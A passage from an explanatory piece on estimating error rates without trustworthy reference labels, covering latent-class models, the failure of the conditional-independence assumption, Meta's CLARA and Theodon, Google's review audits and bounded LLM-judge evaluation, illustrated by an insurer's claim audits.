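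In a real example from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung's lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills.

| Share of affected men missed | First reader | Second reader | Third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the majority | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Latent-class estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error of the estimate | 11.2 points | 17.1 points | 11.9 points |

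Readers looked more accurate when judged against the majority partly because each reader's own vote counted towards it. But the latent-class estimates are very imprecise. The estimated share of men with the condition was 5.4%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the data could not rule out the majority's 4.5%. Walter and Irwig add that the first and third readers may have looked more accurate than the second because they made the same mistakes as each other.

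*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) describes a use of Dawid and Skene's method where nobody could look up the answer. Smyth and colleagues had scientists mark volcanoes in radar images of Venus. To test one scientist, they applied the method to the other scientists' labels and treated the result as correct.

### How many judges it takes

The verdicts can determine the unknown rates only if there are at least as many independent counts as unknown rates. Two auditors produce four counts: claims that both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, and neither flags. The counts must add up to 2,000, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the error rate, plus two accuracy figures for each auditor.

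| Design | Unknown rates | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two auditors, one group of claims | 5 | 3 |
| Two auditors, two groups of claims | 6 | 6 |
| Three auditors, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Four auditors, one group | 9 | 15 |

With two auditors and one group of claims, very different explanations fit the results equally well. In the insurer's double review, about 26 claims were flagged by both auditors and 90 by only one. A true error rate of 2% and the usual accuracy would produce these counts. So would an error rate of 9.6% if the auditors caught only 37% of errors and never raised a false alarm, or an error rate of 1.3% if they caught every error and passed 97.7% of correct approvals. Auditing more claims would not help to choose between these explanations.

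Hui and Walter showed that a second group of claims can supply the missing information. The groups must have different error rates, each judge must be equally accurate in both, and the judges' mistakes must be conditionally independent. The second group then adds three counts but only one unknown, its own error rate.

The equations still have two solutions, one of which swaps right and wrong relative to the other. An analyst can usually discard the one that implies the judges do worse than chance.

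Hui and Walter tested the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group were infected, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine 3.1%. In a separate group of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

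The insurer could try this with physiotherapy claims, of which 1% are wrongly approved, and hospital claims, of which 15% are. But suppose two auditors catch 80% of the errors in hospital claims and only 30% of those in physiotherapy claims, and pass 98% of correct approvals in both groups. The method would estimate the hospital error rate well, at 14.6%, but put the physiotherapy rate at 0.1%. It assumes a sensitivity close to 80% for both groups, so it treats nearly all the physiotherapy flags as false alarms.

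### When shared mistakes look like the truth

The more serious weakness is the assumption of conditional independence. Suppose three auditors review the insurer's sample in an open audit. On 20 of the 40 wrong approvals, the software's decision looks plausible and all three accept it. Each auditor independently has an 80% chance of catching each of the other 20 errors, and raises false alarms at the usual rate.

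Each auditor's true sensitivity is therefore 40%. The latent-class method would estimate it at 80% and the software's error rate at 1%. It would count the 20 plausible errors as correct approvals because no auditor flags them. With three auditors, the model fits the counts perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem.

A fourth auditor leaves six spare counts for testing the model, which can reveal some kinds of dependence but not errors that every auditor accepts. The method might work better with different sorts of evidence, since Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The insurer could combine an auditor's reading of the file with a call to the patient about the date of treatment.

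Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how dependent mistakes affect these estimates. Such mistakes can make the method underrate the best auditor. Suppose two of the insurer's auditors learned from the faulty manual and miss all 25 wrong-year sessions, while a third knows the rule and catches 80% of them. All three catch 80% of the other 15 errors.

| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated specificity |
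|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each auditor with the faulty manual | 30% | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| The auditor who knows the rule | 80% | 80% | 98% | 97% |

The method would estimate the error rate at 0.7%. It would count the third auditor's 20 correct flags on wrong-year sessions as false alarms, because nobody else raised them. An insurer that used these estimates to choose whom to retrain would pick the wrong auditor.

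Analysts now apply the same model to panels of language models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it as one way to measure doubt about a panel's verdicts, again assuming conditional independence. The paper also considers a simpler measure based on how evenly the votes split, which is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, even if every model is wrong. Independence is a poor assumption for such panels, since Hossain and colleagues found that their main panel of ten models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

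### Content moderation at Meta and Google

*CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that Facebook built on these ideas. Facebook measured how much content broke its rules by sending a sample to human reviewers. CLARA used their decisions to estimate the overall share of violations, the probability that each possible answer was correct for each item, and a *confusion matrix* for each reviewer. The matrix gives the probability that the reviewer assigns each label to an item of each true category, so with two categories it contains the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. CLARA could also treat scores from machine-learning models as labels from extra reviewers.

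CLARA asked for another review only when its confidence about an item was too low. According to *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (2020), a post by members of the same team, this required up to 20% fewer reviews in production than a majority vote. That reduction does not show that the final labels were right. The post's example of the trade-off between accuracy and cost uses simulated true answers and simulated reviewer mistakes.

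The post also acknowledges that people's mistakes often depend on how difficult an item is. The company, by then called Meta, addressed this in a successor called Theodon, which Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*. A classifier first scores each item for how likely it is to break the rules. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so Meta sent reviewers extra high-scoring items and weighted the results to correct for this. Theodon let the share of violations and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity vary smoothly with the score. Meta used the estimates to measure violations, monitor reviewers and recalibrate the classifier.

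The 2022 paper reports that Theodon was 1% to 4% better than earlier methods at identifying the true labels in public datasets. Its measure, AUC-PR, summarises how well a method finds positive items without including negative ones, and has a maximum of 1. The results with three labels per item show where the gain came from:

| Method | Film-review sentences | Music clips |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.893 | 0.714 |
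| Fixed accuracy, classifier score ignored | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| Fixed accuracy, score predicts the true label | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| Theodon | 0.965 | 0.862 |

Most of the improvement over the second row, which is close to Dawid and Skene's model, came from using the score to predict the true label. Letting reviewers' accuracy vary added about half a point on the sentences and one point on the music, both within one standard deviation. The researchers tested Theodon on Meta's own work using simulated labels based on logged data. The simulations treated reviewers' mistakes as independent once the score and the true label were fixed, so they could not show how Theodon would handle mistakes that reviewers share for other reasons.

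The person who had labelled the most film-review sentences was better at recognising positive ones when the classifier also gave them a high score. If the same is true of claims, planting only blatant errors would overstate an auditor's sensitivity.

These papers describe Meta's practice in 2020 and 2022, before language models were commonly used as reviewers, and are not a reliable guide to what the company does now.

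In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) of Google used synthetic data in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. Agreement beyond chance was 0.65 on one question and only 0.09 on another. Yang and colleagues took the low figure as a sign that the second question might be badly designed. Comparing agreement across questions can help an organisation find vague rules, but it doesn't estimate any reviewer's accuracy.

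When an experiment is impossible, Yang and colleagues also suggest measuring the effect of seeing earlier reviews with *difference-in-differences*, which compares two groups before and after one of them changes its procedure. Suppose one of the insurer's audit teams stops seeing the software's decisions and its flag rate rises from 2.5% to 3.6%, while another team's rises from 2.5% to 2.7% with no change in procedure. If the two teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount, hiding the decisions would account for 0.9 of the 1.1 percentage points. The insurer still wouldn't know how many of the extra flags were correct.

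### Judging a system that is better than its judges

Lehner considers the possibility that a system is more accurate than the experts who check it. Suppose a system sorts cases into five categories and is right 90% of the time, while an expert is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong categories, the two will agree on only 55% of cases. Anyone who treated the expert's answers as correct would report that the system was 55% accurate.

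Lehner's method first estimates the experts' accuracy from how often they agree with one another. If every expert is right with probability *c*, and picks each of the other *k* − 1 categories equally often when wrong, two experts agree with probability:

agreement = *c*² + (1 − *c*)² / (*k* − 1)

In his example, four experts sort ten cases into four categories and agree in 33% of the pairwise comparisons, which implies that the experts are 50% accurate. The method then estimates how common each category is and calculates the probability of each answer for each case. It uses the system's rate of agreement with the most probable answers to estimate that the system is 73% accurate, even though the experts' agreement would normally be considered far too low for their labels to be useful. The example has only ten cases, so it illustrates the calculation but does not give a reliable estimate.

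In simulations with three experts who were each 60% accurate, the estimates for 200 cases were consistently within ten percentage points of the system's true accuracy. This was true even when the system was much better than the experts, as long as the method's assumptions held.

The estimates were less accurate when some cases were harder than others and some mistakes were more common. The experts then agreed with each other more often than their accuracy would predict, so the method overestimated their accuracy and attributed too many disagreements to errors by the system. When the experts were about 40% accurate and the system about 90%, the method estimated the system's accuracy at around 60%. Lehner calls this underestimate conservative, but the method could overestimate the accuracy of a system that had learned the experts' mistakes.

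The equal-accuracy assumption also fits the insurer poorly. With only "right" and "wrong" as categories, it means that sensitivity equals specificity. The two auditors agree on 95.5% of claims, so the method would put both figures at 97.7%. It would then estimate that 1.3% of approvals are wrong instead of 2%, because auditors with that sensitivity would miss hardly any errors.

### Putting bounds on a judge's mistakes

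An analyst who doesn't know a judge's exact accuracy may still be able to rule out some values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to estimate how often a language model fails. The method combines a small set of answers labelled by both people and a model judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It looks for the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all these labels most probable, keeping the last two within set bounds.

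The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in the paper's experiments they come from the human labels, as ranges that should contain each true value with 75% probability. The method therefore needs human labels as well as bounds, and it treats those labels as correct, so it helps when there are too few expert labels but not when the experts make mistakes.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that did not divide the data into groups, roughly the gain from collecting 10% more human labels. A version that set separate bounds for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The theory covers fixed accuracy values, but not ranges estimated from labels that the method then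 reuses.

As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, specificity matters most when errors are rare. According to Shen and colleagues' formula, a small mistake about specificity would bias the insurer's estimate 49 times as much as an equal mistake about sensitivity.

### Reporting a range

If the insurer has no reliable reference labels but can put bounds on the auditor's accuracy, it can calculate the range of error rates consistent with those bounds. This is a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats a calculation under different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. Suppose the auditor marked 3.56% of approvals wrong, and the insurer knows only that the auditor's specificity is between 97% and 99%. If sensitivity is 80%, the true error rate could be from 0.7% to 3.2%, or about 730 to 3,240 errors among 100,000 approvals.

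The insurer may be unsure of the sensitivity as well:

| True error rate if | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity is 97% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Specificity is 98% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Specificity is 99% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

These figures leave out sampling error. Adding a 95% margin around the 3.56% from 2,000 claims, with sensitivity fixed at 80%, widens the range to between zero and 4.3%. An audit of 20,000 claims would narrow it only to between 0.4% and 3.6%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the auditor's specificity.

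The range may be enough for a decision, even though it doesn't show which rates are more likely. If the insurer would suspend automatic approval only at an error rate above 5%, every figure here supports leaving the software on. If the limit were 3%, the insurer would need to know the specificity more precisely. Measuring it to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 approvals that the insurer could be sure were right. The range would then run from 1.4% to 2.6%, assuming 80% sensitivity and ignoring sampling error in the audit.
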